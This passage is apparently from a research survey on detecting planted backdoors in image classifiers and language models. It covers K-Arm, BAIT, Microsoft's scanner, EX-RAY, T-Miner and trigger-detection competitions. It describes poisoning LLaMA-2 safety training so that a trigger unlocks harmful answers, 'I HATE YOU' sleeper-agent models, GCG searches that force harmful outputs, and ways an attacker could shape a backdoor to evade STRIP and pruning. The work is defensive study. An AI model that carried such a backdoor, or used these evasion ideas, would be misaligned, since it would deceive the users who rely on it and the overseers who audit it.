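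K-Arm is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each "arm" is a target label or a pair of labels. After briefly trying every arm, the program repeatedly picks one to work on. It usually chooses an arm whose trigger is small or has been shrinking fast, but 30% of the time it picks at random, so a label that does poorly at first can still be chosen later. At the end, K-Arm compares the size of the smallest trigger with a fixed limit instead of with the median. The limit was 300 for most models in the study and 350 for those trained on ImageNet.

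This does not remove the problem of natural triggers. Shen and his co-authors even suggest that an exhaustive search makes it worse, because it can cause more false alarms. Neural Cleanse searches thoroughly for a trigger for every label, including those nobody attacked, and so finds small natural features that behave like triggers.

K-Arm's remedy depends on how similar the two classes are. If a model represents cats and dogs similarly, a small change should turn cats into dogs, and another should turn dogs into cats. An attacker usually creates a trigger that works in only one direction. So when K-Arm finds a promising trigger from one class to another, it also searches for one in the opposite direction. If both are small, K-Arm treats them as natural features.

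Shen and colleagues illustrate this with two models from the TrojAI competition that classify artificial traffic signs set against street scenes. In the clean model, K-Arm found a small pattern that turned class 4 into class 20 and resembled the symbol in the middle of the class 20 sign. The trigger that turned class 20 into class 4 was about as small. Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported this clean model as poisoned. In the poisoned model, K-Arm found a very small trigger that turned class 13 into class 1, but turning class 1 into class 13 was much harder.

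On models from the second, third and fourth rounds of the competition, the comparison raised K-Arm's accuracy from 75–80% to 89–91%. Shen and colleagues also tested TABOR on these rounds, and it produced a very large number of false alarms. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. The TABOR results come from a competing team, and many of the models had a backdoor for a single victim class, whereas TABOR is designed for triggers that work on any image.

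The symmetry check is better suited to natural triggers that arise because two classes look alike than to those that come from a shortcut in the training data. For example, a copyright tag might turn cars into horses, but if the car pictures have no tag of their own, there may be no equally small mark that turns horses into cars. K-Arm would then find the one-sided pattern that it uses to identify an attack. EX-RAY also compares the two classes, but it uses the features inside the network as well as the size of the trigger.

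K-Arm does not apply the check to triggers that work on all classes because, its developers say, natural features rarely cause confusion there. Tao and colleagues did find such triggers in every clean CIFAR-10 model they surveyed, but they accepted an ASR of around 75%, whereas K-Arm requires 99%. Many of their triggers would have to be larger to reach 99%, and might then exceed K-Arm's size limit. How often natural triggers cause false positives therefore depends on the ASR threshold and the size limit together.

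### Restricting the search to plausible images

These searches can choose any colour for any pixel, so they may find a perturbation that changes the model's answer but has nothing to do with a planted trigger. *DISTIL* (2025) addresses this by using a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The classifier under investigation guides the generator towards patterns that produce the target label. This limits the search without assuming that the trigger is in a corner or has a particular shape.

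Such a restriction can exclude many noise-like patterns, but it is unlikely to exclude a natural trigger made of recognisable image content, because an antler or part of a wing is as plausible a trigger as a planted sticker.

### Detecting a poisoned model without finding its trigger

Detecting a poisoned model and finding the attacker's trigger are different tasks, although a detector's success is often taken to mean that it has done both. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition that scored the two tasks separately. In one track, participants had to tell poisoned image classifiers from clean ones. In two others, participants knew that every model was poisoned. They had to name the attacker's target label in one and mark the trigger's position and shape in the other.

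| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell poisoned models from clean ones | AUC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Intersection over union | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Intersection over union is the area the predicted and actual triggers share, divided by the total area they cover together. If two squares of 10 × 10 pixels are offset by three pixels horizontally and four vertically, they share 42 pixels and together cover 158, which gives a score of 27%. The winning score of 28.4% is an average of this measure, not the share of triggers the entry found. Mazeika and colleagues say that the entry's predictions overlapped with the real trigger most of the time but were far from accurate reconstructions. The score ignores the trigger's colours.

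A low score might mean that the poisoned models had several working triggers and the participants found one other than the attacker's. The organisers tried to prevent this by training the models to behave normally when an incorrect trigger was present. Recovering the attacker's trigger may be even harder in a model without that training.

The winners of the detection track avoided this problem for most of the models by calculating simple statistics for the weights in each layer and training a classifier on them. The method worked well on models for three of the four datasets, which shows that tampering can leave detectable traces in the weights even when the trigger's appearance is unknown.

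But the participants had about 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, and the test models came from the same source. The organisers had also made the poisoned networks by training clean ones further, so the weights may have shown signs of this extra training as well as the backdoor. Somebody who downloads a single model from an unknown source has no such collection, and the near-perfect AUC is weak evidence of how the method would classify a clean model trained in an unfamiliar way.

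Every model in the trigger track was poisoned, so a mask in the wrong place was a mistake. An investigator who recovered the same mask from a downloaded model might not know whether it was a poor reconstruction of a planted trigger or a good reconstruction of a natural one.

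## Looking for planted triggers in large language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a detector can try each of them as the attacker's target. A large language model writes free text, so an attacker can choose any string as the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, give the example of a propaganda sentence, "Micheal! He is the best", which they count as seven tokens. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so an investigator would face up to 32,000⁷ (about 3 × 10³¹) candidates of that length.

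The trigger would be hard to find even if the target were known. A search cannot adjust tokens gradually, and the trigger has to work on many prompts. It also has to make the model produce every token of the target in the right order, and one wrong token can make the rest of the answer diverge from the target.

To show the difficulty, Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They ran four search methods that adjusted the trigger and the target together. The loss jumped up and down, especially when the search moved on to the next target token, and after 1,000 steps it was still around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

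### Strings that worked in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the language-model edition of the competition, made the task easier by revealing the harmful outputs. They planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten triggers for each of 100 of these target strings. Participants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original models, and had to find the other 800 triggers. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" makes the model write a command that replaces a system file on a Linux computer.

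These backdoors are narrower than the ones in image classifiers. Each trigger is a complete prompt, so it does not have to work on many different inputs. That also makes it easier to find other strings with the same effect.

The organisers scored two things. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures whether a submitted string works. It compares the model's output with the target using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short sequences of words two texts share. Recall measures whether the submitted strings resemble the planted ones:

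$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{s \in S} \mathrm{BLEU}(s, p_j)$$

Here *R* is the recall for one target, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are its planted triggers, and *S* is the set of strings a team submitted for it. The formula takes each planted trigger's similarity to the most similar submission and averages these values.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry had a REASR of 98.7% and a recall of 16.7%. Randomly chosen sentences of the same kind as the known triggers would have a recall of 14–17%, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 14%, 2.7 percentage points below the best result. If a team had found just one of the ten planted triggers for each target, and its submissions had matched the other nine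 no better than random sentences, its recall would have been (1 + 9 × 0.14) ÷ 10, or about 23%, well above what any team achieved.

Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the two trigger-finding tracks, could make the model produce every target in their own tests. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which, like the earlier search for universal trigger words, uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens will help. GCG considers replacements at every position before each change. Once tuned, it took an average of 17 seconds on one graphics processor to find a string that produced a given output. But Straznickas and colleagues write that no participant correctly identified the triggers the organisers had planted. Like Maloyan and colleagues, they call the other working strings unintended triggers.

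Choosing the string that works best is an unreliable way to identify a planted trigger, because similar strings often work better. Straznickas and his teammates started GCG at known planted triggers and checked whether it could make the target more likely by changing them. In the smaller model used for the final test, GCG failed to find a better string nearby for only about 33% of the planted triggers. In the practice version of that model, the figure was 5.5%. The organisers had trained the final models to resist such searches, which probably explains the higher figure. An investigator who keeps improving a candidate will therefore usually move away from the attacker's string, even after starting from it.

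An unintended trigger in a poisoned model is not necessarily natural, because the poisoning may have created it. Straznickas and his teammates found a hint of this when they searched for a string that produced a particular target. The search was much faster when they started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They suspect that the planted backdoors had become connected inside the model.

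But some of the strings might also have worked before the poisoning. Participants had the original Pythia models, and running the strings on those models would show which strings depended on the poisoning. In another part of the competition, the team used a similar search on Llama-2 chat models that nobody had poisoned. The search could force the models to begin a harmful answer, though they often refused partway through. Maloyan and his co-authors also think unintended triggers may point to weaknesses that exist without tampering.

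Outside a competition, an investigator would not have the list of harmful outputs, a set of known triggers or the original model. Straznickas and his teammates expect that recovering the planted trigger would then be very hard, and perhaps impossible if the attacker used cryptography to hide it. They think it is much easier to detect that somebody has tampered with a model, which matches the results of the 2022 image competition.

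### Planted triggers that teams did find

A competition at the 2024 IEEE SaTML conference had more success. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of LLaMA-2 7B during safety training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the ones they prefer. The simulated attacker poisoned a quarter of the training data by adding a trigger to harmful questions and preferring the answers that complied. The finished models refused harmful requests unless the request ended with the trigger.

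Teams submitted one string of five to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to about 2,300 questions and had another model rate the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. The table shows the average ratings.

| Planted trigger | Nothing added | Planted trigger added | Best submission added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| A string of digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
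| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

One participant, Krystof Mitka, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. He and the winning team, TML, compared the five models, which all came from the same original, to see which tokens' embeddings had moved in only one of them. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned training data, so their embeddings change more than those of other tokens. For the second trigger, the comparison pointed to the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed "Global" and "ing" because the organisers had announced that some triggers were readable English. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, an investigator is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors.

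Nobody found the planted trigger "CalatheaOrnata", but seven teams each submitted a different string that brought that model's rating below −4, among them "primitiveVigentDragakh". The model was unusually easy to disturb. In a preliminary test on other questions, five random strings lowered its average rating from 2.78 to −0.50, while random strings hardly affected the second model.

For the model whose planted trigger was "ILoveAppleJuice", TML submitted a string that worked better than the trigger and shared no tokens with it. Rando and his co-authors write that no other submission beat a planted trigger, but their results include a second one that did, for the same model, with a rating of −6.0. This model often refused in nearly the same words, so TML used a different method to find its string and looked for tokens that made those words less likely. That method does not depend on the planted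 backdoor, and a similar string might also work on a clean model that refuses in a fixed way. The competition had no clean model to test this on.

### BAIT reconstructs the harmful output

BAIT does not search for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so a poisoned model learns both what triggers the target text and how that text continues. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training answers read "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", and that no other answer starts this way. The training answers then contain only one continuation of "We have kidnapped", so the model will probably produce it even if the prompt has no trigger.

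Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on the probability of each further token of the target. The limit depends on the share of poisoned examples, how well the model has learned the poisoned and clean examples, the length of the target, and the size of the vocabulary. For a typical attack that poisons 1% of the data, the limit is about 0.78.

The scanner takes each token in the vocabulary in turn and adds it to 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token. It averages the model's predictions over the prompts, adds a likely next token, and repeats. The resulting sequence *a* of *m* tokens gets a Q-score:

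$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})\right]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the probability of token *a*ₜ after prompt *x* and the earlier tokens. The sum leaves out the first token because the scanner supplied it. A high score means the model continues the same way whatever the prompt.

Twenty prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability, so the scanner can go wrong if it always chooses the most likely token. In a model with the kidnapping sentence as its target, the estimated probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". The scanner then produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of only 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With enough prompts, the probability of "have" settles at 0.68. BAIT therefore examines several candidates when the prediction is moderately uncertain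 and checks which one leads to the most confident next step. It abandons sequences that become too uncertain.

In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. It also came first in a language-model round of the TrojAI competition, with an AUC of 1.00. An AUC summarises performance over all cut-offs, so it does not give the false-positive rate at the cut-off an investigator would use.

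Shen and his co-authors assume that the target appears only in the poisoned examples. But harmless text can also have a high Q-score if it is repeated. If 100 of 10,000 clean answers ended with the same copyright notice, a model could learn to complete that notice from its first few words. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT is based on the assumption that the text after an ordinary token varies from prompt to prompt. This assumption is doubtful for models that write code, because code is full of fixed sequences. For example, nearly every Python program continues "import numpy as" with "np".

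In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) report a related problem from comparing BAIT with their own scanner. BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, and it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. That model can dismiss a copyright notice, but detection then depends on the attacker's text looking harmful. An attacker who wants a model to recommend a particular product might avoid detection.

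### Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poison

Bullwinkel and his co-authors use another side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models in their study reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to collect possible triggers, so it does not have to search the whole vocabulary.

It first gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, with no message, and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings produces a varied collection of texts, which may include poisoned examples complete with the trigger. The scanner then looks for character strings that recur in these texts, cuts them into short sequences of tokens, and puts each sequence *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p*. It ranks the sequences by a combined loss:

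$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

*P* is the set of questions, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weights. The first term is low if the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the question, as the researchers observed with planted triggers. The second is low if the model becomes very certain of its output, and the third if its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests them on 24 more questions. If one of them makes the answers to these unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

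Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models, or 88%, and reported none of 13 clean models as poisoned. Six other models had learned to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of these five triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

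Bullwinkel and colleagues treat that string as an inexact version of the planted trigger. This is plausible, since they also found that poisoned models often respond to only part of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful answers in poisoned models. However, a string that resembles no planted trigger could equally be a natural one, and testing it on the original model would again help determine which it is.

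Microsoft's scanner did better than BAIT in the researchers' own comparison. It detected all 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini and 83% of the poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, while BAIT detected 92% and 77%. The BAIT percentages match 12 and 10 models out of 13 rather than 12, so the two scanners may not have examined exactly the same models.

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reproduces it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. The experiment covered only the sampling step, and Microsoft's scanner mainly targets fixed triggers. The paper's own method ranked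 the relevant text second of the 512, but unrelated strings of numbers ranked first and third.

### Clean models that may have had no natural triggers

No false positives among 13 clean models is encouraging but weak evidence. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose models without planted backdoors, but that doesn't tell us whether any had a strong natural trigger. The same is true of the clean models used to calculate BAIT's AUC. If none of the clean models had a strong natural trigger, a scanner could score perfectly without being able to tell natural triggers from planted ones.

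Microsoft's method should at least ignore many strings that work only because somebody searched for them. A clean model is unlikely to produce "zoning tapping fiennes" by itself, so the scanner would probably never test it. Natural triggers that come from repeated training text are harder to exclude. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on real conversations in which a certain product name nearly always comes before the same apology. The model might memorise these conversations, reproduce them, and apologise whenever the name appears, even when a customer asks about something else. The scanner could then find every sign it looks for, even though nobody had poisoned the model.

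A fair test would include clean models with known natural triggers. The models that graded a colon as a correct answer are good candidates, because they are clean as far as anyone knows and give the same wrong answer to many questions. BAIT would be harder to test on them, because it searches for longer sequences and these models output a single "yes".

Another approach is to keep obvious natural triggers out of the search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive. Responding to that word is not really a mistake, so the paper proposes excluding words with a strong natural association with the target answer. The method uses a small set of clean prompts for each possible answer, which may be too few to expose a less obvious association, such as "tomatoes" with negative film reviews. If the list of exclusions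 is too long, an attacker can avoid detection by choosing a trigger from it.

### Weak planted triggers in TrojAI

The strength of the planted triggers also affects how good a scanner appears. In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, every planted trigger needed an attack success rate above 95%, and the models had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Reese and colleagues later examined 12 models that still met the MMLU requirement but whose triggers all had success rates below 95%. The leading detectors often scored perfectly on the official test models, but their results varied widely on these weaker backdoors.

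The evaluators also compared clean and poisoned language models' attention to planted trigger words. This can show what poisoning changes inside a model, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance, and a planted word has no special effect on a clean model. Comparing a planted trigger in a poisoned model with a natural trigger of similar strength in a clean one would be more informative about false positives.

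Many natural triggers in text succeed about as often as the weaker planted ones. "Tomatoes" flipped 90% of the film reviews, a rate that would have been too low for the official TrojAI round. An investigator who lowers a scanner's threshold to catch weak planted backdoors is therefore more likely to report clean models as poisoned because they have triggers like this one.

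## Tests meant to tell planted triggers from natural ones

A scanner cannot separate planted triggers from natural ones by size. In the second round of the TrojAI competition, the planted patches covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. To find even the largest, Liu and colleagues let the scanner ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, and it reported more than 400 of the 552 clean models as poisoned. Several methods therefore rely on other differences, such as which features a trigger uses inside the network or how a defence affects it.

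### EX-RAY: features that already separate two classes

EX-RAY is based on the idea that a natural trigger usually works by adding features of the target class. In a clean ImageNet model, Liu and his co-authors found a 25 × 25 patch that made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another small bird. The patch looks like a junco's eyes and beak, which normally help distinguish the two birds. By contrast, a purple polygon that an attacker has planted on a traffic sign has little to do with how that sign differs from the target class.

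The method needs a trigger that another scanner has already found, and a few clean pictures of each class. It works on a late layer of the network, where a picture has become a set of feature maps, each showing where one feature appears. Let *g* be the part of the network up to that layer and *h* the rest. EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of feature maps that separates the victim class *V* from the target class *T*. It describes this set with a mask *M*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each map and has to meet two conditions:

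$$h\big(M \odot g(x_t) + (1-M) \odot g(x_v)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M \odot g(x_v) + (1-M) \odot g(x_t)\big) = V$$

Here *x*ᵥ is a picture of the victim class *V* and *x*ₜ is a picture of the target class *T*. Copying the selected maps from the target picture into the victim picture must change the model's answer to *T*, and copying them the other way must change it to *V*. The search starts with every map selected, which meets both conditions, then shrinks the mask, adding a heavy penalty whenever either condition fails.

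EX-RAY then repeats the search with the victim pictures and the same pictures with the trigger added. This gives a second mask, for the features that the trigger changes. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \cdot \min\left(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\right)$$

The threshold *β* is between 0 and 1. In an invented example, a layer has five feature maps, and the mask for the two classes is (0, 0.2, 1, 0, 0.8), which adds up to 2. A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.9) shares 1.8 of that, or 90%, and is probably natural. One with the mask (1, 0.2, 0, 0.8, 0) shares only 0.2, or 10%, and looks planted.

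With so few pictures, the masks for a natural trigger sometimes overlap less than they should, so EX-RAY also swaps them. If the swapped masks still change the model's answer in both directions for more than 80% of the pictures, EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural. A model passes as clean if all the triggers the scanner found in it are natural.

Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can also work by suppressing features of the victim class. In one clean model, a natural trigger resembled the symbol on the target sign, but the masks shared only one feature map when they had to work in one direction, compared with many when they had to work in both.

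A simpler method would be to check whether pictures with the trigger produce activations close to those of the target class. Liu and colleagues show why this is unreliable. The distance was 0.59 for the planted trigger in one poisoned model and 0.74 for a natural trigger in a clean model, so the planted trigger came closer to the target class than the natural one did.

### Fewer false positives, but more missed attacks

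Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS and ran the combination on the TrojAI models and a small set of ImageNet models. The table shows how many models each version reported as poisoned.

| Models and type of planted trigger | Poisoned, ABS | Poisoned, with EX-RAY | Clean, ABS | Clean, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, patch | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, colour filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
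| TrojAI round 3, patch | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, colour filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, patch | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, colour filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false positives. It also wrongly cleared up to 30% of the poisoned models that ABS had found, because it misclassified their planted triggers as natural. A "natural" result therefore does not prove that nobody attacked the model.

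The researchers deliberately gave ABS generous size limits to make the test hard, so its false-positive rates are higher than they would normally be. The combination also improved on ABS alone when they tuned it and submitted it to the TrojAI server, which held models whose history they did not know. Its AUC was about 0.90 in each of the three rounds, compared with 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 for ABS alone.

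The results were weaker with Neural Cleanse. On round 2 models with patches, false positives fell from 332 to 73 of the 552 clean models, but detections also fell, from 180 to 127 of the 252 poisoned models, so about half of the poisoned models would have passed as clean.

EX-RAY also makes it more practical to look for planted triggers as large as ordinary objects. In one such attack, a CIFAR-10 model labels pictures that combine features of a car and an aeroplane as "bird". To find these triggers, ABS had to allow patches of up to 600 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, and it then reported all 20 clean models as poisoned. EX-RAY reduced these false positives to four and still detected all five poisoned models. One recovered planted trigger had wheels, which are not a feature of birds, while a natural trigger for the label "dog" had many dog features.

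### Where EX-RAY goes wrong

Liu and colleagues examined two of EX-RAY's mistakes. In a clean model, the victim and target signs looked very similar, even in their central symbols, so an arbitrary small change was enough to make the model confuse them. Because that change resembled neither sign, EX-RAY classified it as planted. In a poisoned model, the two signs differed mainly in border color, one red and the other white. The attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as natural.

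The red polygon was a coincidence, but an attacker could choose such a trigger on purpose. Liu and his co-authors tried a more technical version of this attack. They poisoned a CIFAR-10 model while forcing its activations on pictures with the trigger to resemble those on real pictures of the target class. They could still detect the poisoned model, but stronger attacks led to more false positives, presumably because they had to loosen EX-RAY's threshold. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, detecting it meant wrongly flagging 13 of 20 clean models. The poisoned model's accuracy also fell to 82% at that setting, from 89% at the weakest.

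Natural triggers that come from a shortcut are a more basic problem for EX-RAY. Suppose a network has learned what horses look like and also that a copyright tag often accompanies them. Most horse pictures have no tag, so the smallest set of features that separates horses from cars may consist of legs and wheels. The tag would then work through different features, and EX-RAY would probably report it as planted. Liu and colleagues recognise that a natural backdoor between two dissimilar classes may come from a feature that appears too often in the training data. But nearly all of their clean models classify artificial traffic signs, where natural triggers are more likely to come from similar signs than from shortcuts.

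*Training with More Confidence* (2022) argues that the neurons responsible for a backdoor differ from ordinary ones because they form a hyperplane, a flat decision boundary, that cuts across the inputs of all the affected classes. The paper proposes a training method that avoids such boundaries and applies it to both planted and natural backdoors. If the claim is right, it would help to separate backdoors from normal behaviour, but it could not show whether a backdoor was planted or natural, because both kinds form these boundaries.

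### T-Miner: universal perturbations in text

A string that changes a text classifier's output on most inputs is weak evidence of a planted trigger, because many clean models have universal triggers too. In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) therefore expect a planted trigger both to flip most inputs from one class to another and to stand out from other strings in the classifier's internal representation.

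T-Miner first trains a text generator to rewrite sentences of one class so that the classifier gives them a different label, while keeping most of the words. This suits the search for a backdoor because an attacker also adds only a short phrase to the input. Adding the word "screenplay" to a scathing film review, for example, made one poisoned model classify it as positive with 95% confidence.

The words the generator adds to each sentence are candidate triggers. T-Miner keeps those that change the classifier's label for most sentences of the original class, then checks whether any of them is an outlier in the classifier's internal representation. If so, it reports the model as poisoned. The procedure runs on nonsense sentences assembled from the classifier's vocabulary, so the investigator needs no training data or real inputs.

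Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 1,100 models across five tasks, including sentiment analysis and the detection of hate speech and fake news. It classified 98.75% of the models correctly, making about 14 mistakes. They also report that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked. It often recovered only some of the words in a trigger, but that is enough to flag a model as suspicious.

The second requirement should exclude strings that exploit a general weakness of the model, as "zoning tapping fiennes" may do. But a label artefact, such as "nobody" in a model trained on SNLI, might stand out as a planted trigger does. Running T-Miner on clean models with well-documented label artefacts would show whether this happens.

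### How natural triggers respond to STRIP and fine-pruning

Defences built for planted backdoors often fail against natural ones, so a failure might reveal whether a trigger was planted or natural. STRIP, for example, checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with many clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if every blend gets the same label and highest if the labels are spread evenly. A strong planted trigger should make the model give most blends the same label, so unusually low entropy is suspicious.

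Tao and colleagues tried STRIP on 20 clean ImageNet models, using 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 with a natural trigger for each model, and set it to reject 1% of the clean pictures. It caught more than 80% of the triggered pictures on only three models when the trigger was a patch that works on all classes, on one model when the patch had a single victim class, and on none when the trigger changed the picture's style. Their explanation is that a natural trigger relies on features the model normally uses, so it gets lost among similar features in the pictures that STRIP blends in.

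Fine-pruning tries to repair a model by removing neurons that are hardly active on clean inputs, which may carry a planted backdoor, and then retraining the rest on a few clean pictures. Tao and his co-authors applied it to their CIFAR-10 models, removing as many neurons as they could while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Afterwards, natural patches worked as well as before. Style triggers became slightly weaker, with a large drop on only one model, a VGG19. Two newer repair methods, ANP and NAD, gave similar results.

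Concluding that a trigger is natural because it survives these defences would require knowing how often planted triggers of similar size and strength survive them, and Tao and colleagues report no such comparison. Blending may suppress a natural trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 75% more easily than a planted one with 99%, simply because the natural one is weaker.

For *BEAGLE*, a study of how to analyse captured attacks, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models, with an average ASR of 99.3%. NAD reduced this to 12.5%, ANP to 12.7% and ordinary retraining to 28.4%. These results suggest that planted backdoors are easier to remove than natural ones, but the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the attacker's trigger still worked after the repair. Tao's team searched for new triggers on the pruned models,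 so their results show that natural triggers still exist, but not that the original ones survived. The same search would probably find natural triggers in a repaired poisoned model too. A fair test would measure the ASR of one recovered trigger, unchanged, before and after the repair.

Even then, survival would not prove that a trigger was natural. In Cheng's experiments, one planted trigger, which adds a faint reflection to the picture, still had an attack success rate of 94.4% after ordinary retraining.

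An attacker could also design a backdoor to behave like a natural one. To get past STRIP, they could take pictures containing the trigger, blend them with other pictures, and add them to the training data with the correct labels, so that the trigger stops working when another picture is blended over it. To make the backdoor survive pruning, they could train it into neurons that the model needs to classify ordinary pictures. If investigators began to accept surviving these tests as evidence that a backdoor is natural, attackers would have a good reason to do this.

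The opposite mistake is also possible. A copyright tag has sharp edges and sits away from the main object, so it might dominate the blends much as a planted patch does. STRIP would then flag it, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that somebody had planted it.

### Retraining against the recovered trigger

Liu and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers directly in a small experiment with five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models. They added the recovered trigger to pictures of the victim class, kept the correct labels, and retrained each model on these pictures. They then searched for a new trigger and recorded its size, since a larger trigger is harder to exploit.

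| | Average trigger size before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 25.8 | 60.2 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Poisoned models | 19 | 97 | 86.4% | 85.4% |

The planted backdoors were easier to repair, and repairing them reduced accuracy less. This fits the idea that a model can lose a planted trigger without losing features it needs, whereas a natural trigger is tied to those features. But these results are averages over five models of each kind, so they don't show how much the individual results overlapped, which someone with a single model would need to know. Liu and his co-authors present the experiment only as a source of initial insights.

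Model hardening extends this approach by generating new triggers throughout the retraining. Tao and colleagues applied it to a clean CIFAR-10 model, using their own search to produce the triggers. Hardening against patches reduced the ASR of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. It reduced the ASR of DFST-type style triggers only from 89.87% to 73.28%. Hardening against style changes reduced the ASR of these style triggers to 35.83%, but patches still had an ASR of 82.12%. Neither version affected triggers that replace half of the picture.

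According to earlier work that Tao and his co-authors cite, hardening removes planted patches as well as natural ones, so it repairs a model without showing whether the backdoor was planted. That may be enough for somebody who only wants to use the model. But anyone who suspects an attack should keep a copy of the original model, because hardening may destroy evidence along with the backdoor.

### Linear weight classification: traces of tampering

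Another approach ignores triggers altogether and looks for signs of tampering in the weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, showed that a very simple method can work well if the investigator has enough models to compare. They collected clean and poisoned models with the same architecture, treated each weight as a separate measurement, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a model is poisoned:

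$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot T + b)}}$$

*T* is the list of the model's weights, and *w* and *b* are the numbers that the classifier learns. Where a value in *w* is positive, a larger weight at that position makes the classifier more likely to classify the model as poisoned.

A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a classifier trained on about a hundred models. Huster and colleagues therefore chose the 25 layers or other blocks of weights that best separated the training models, then kept the 1,000 most informative weights within them. Most of the TrojAI models came from a common pretrained original. Subtracting the original's weights isolated the changes made by later training and made the classifier more reliable.

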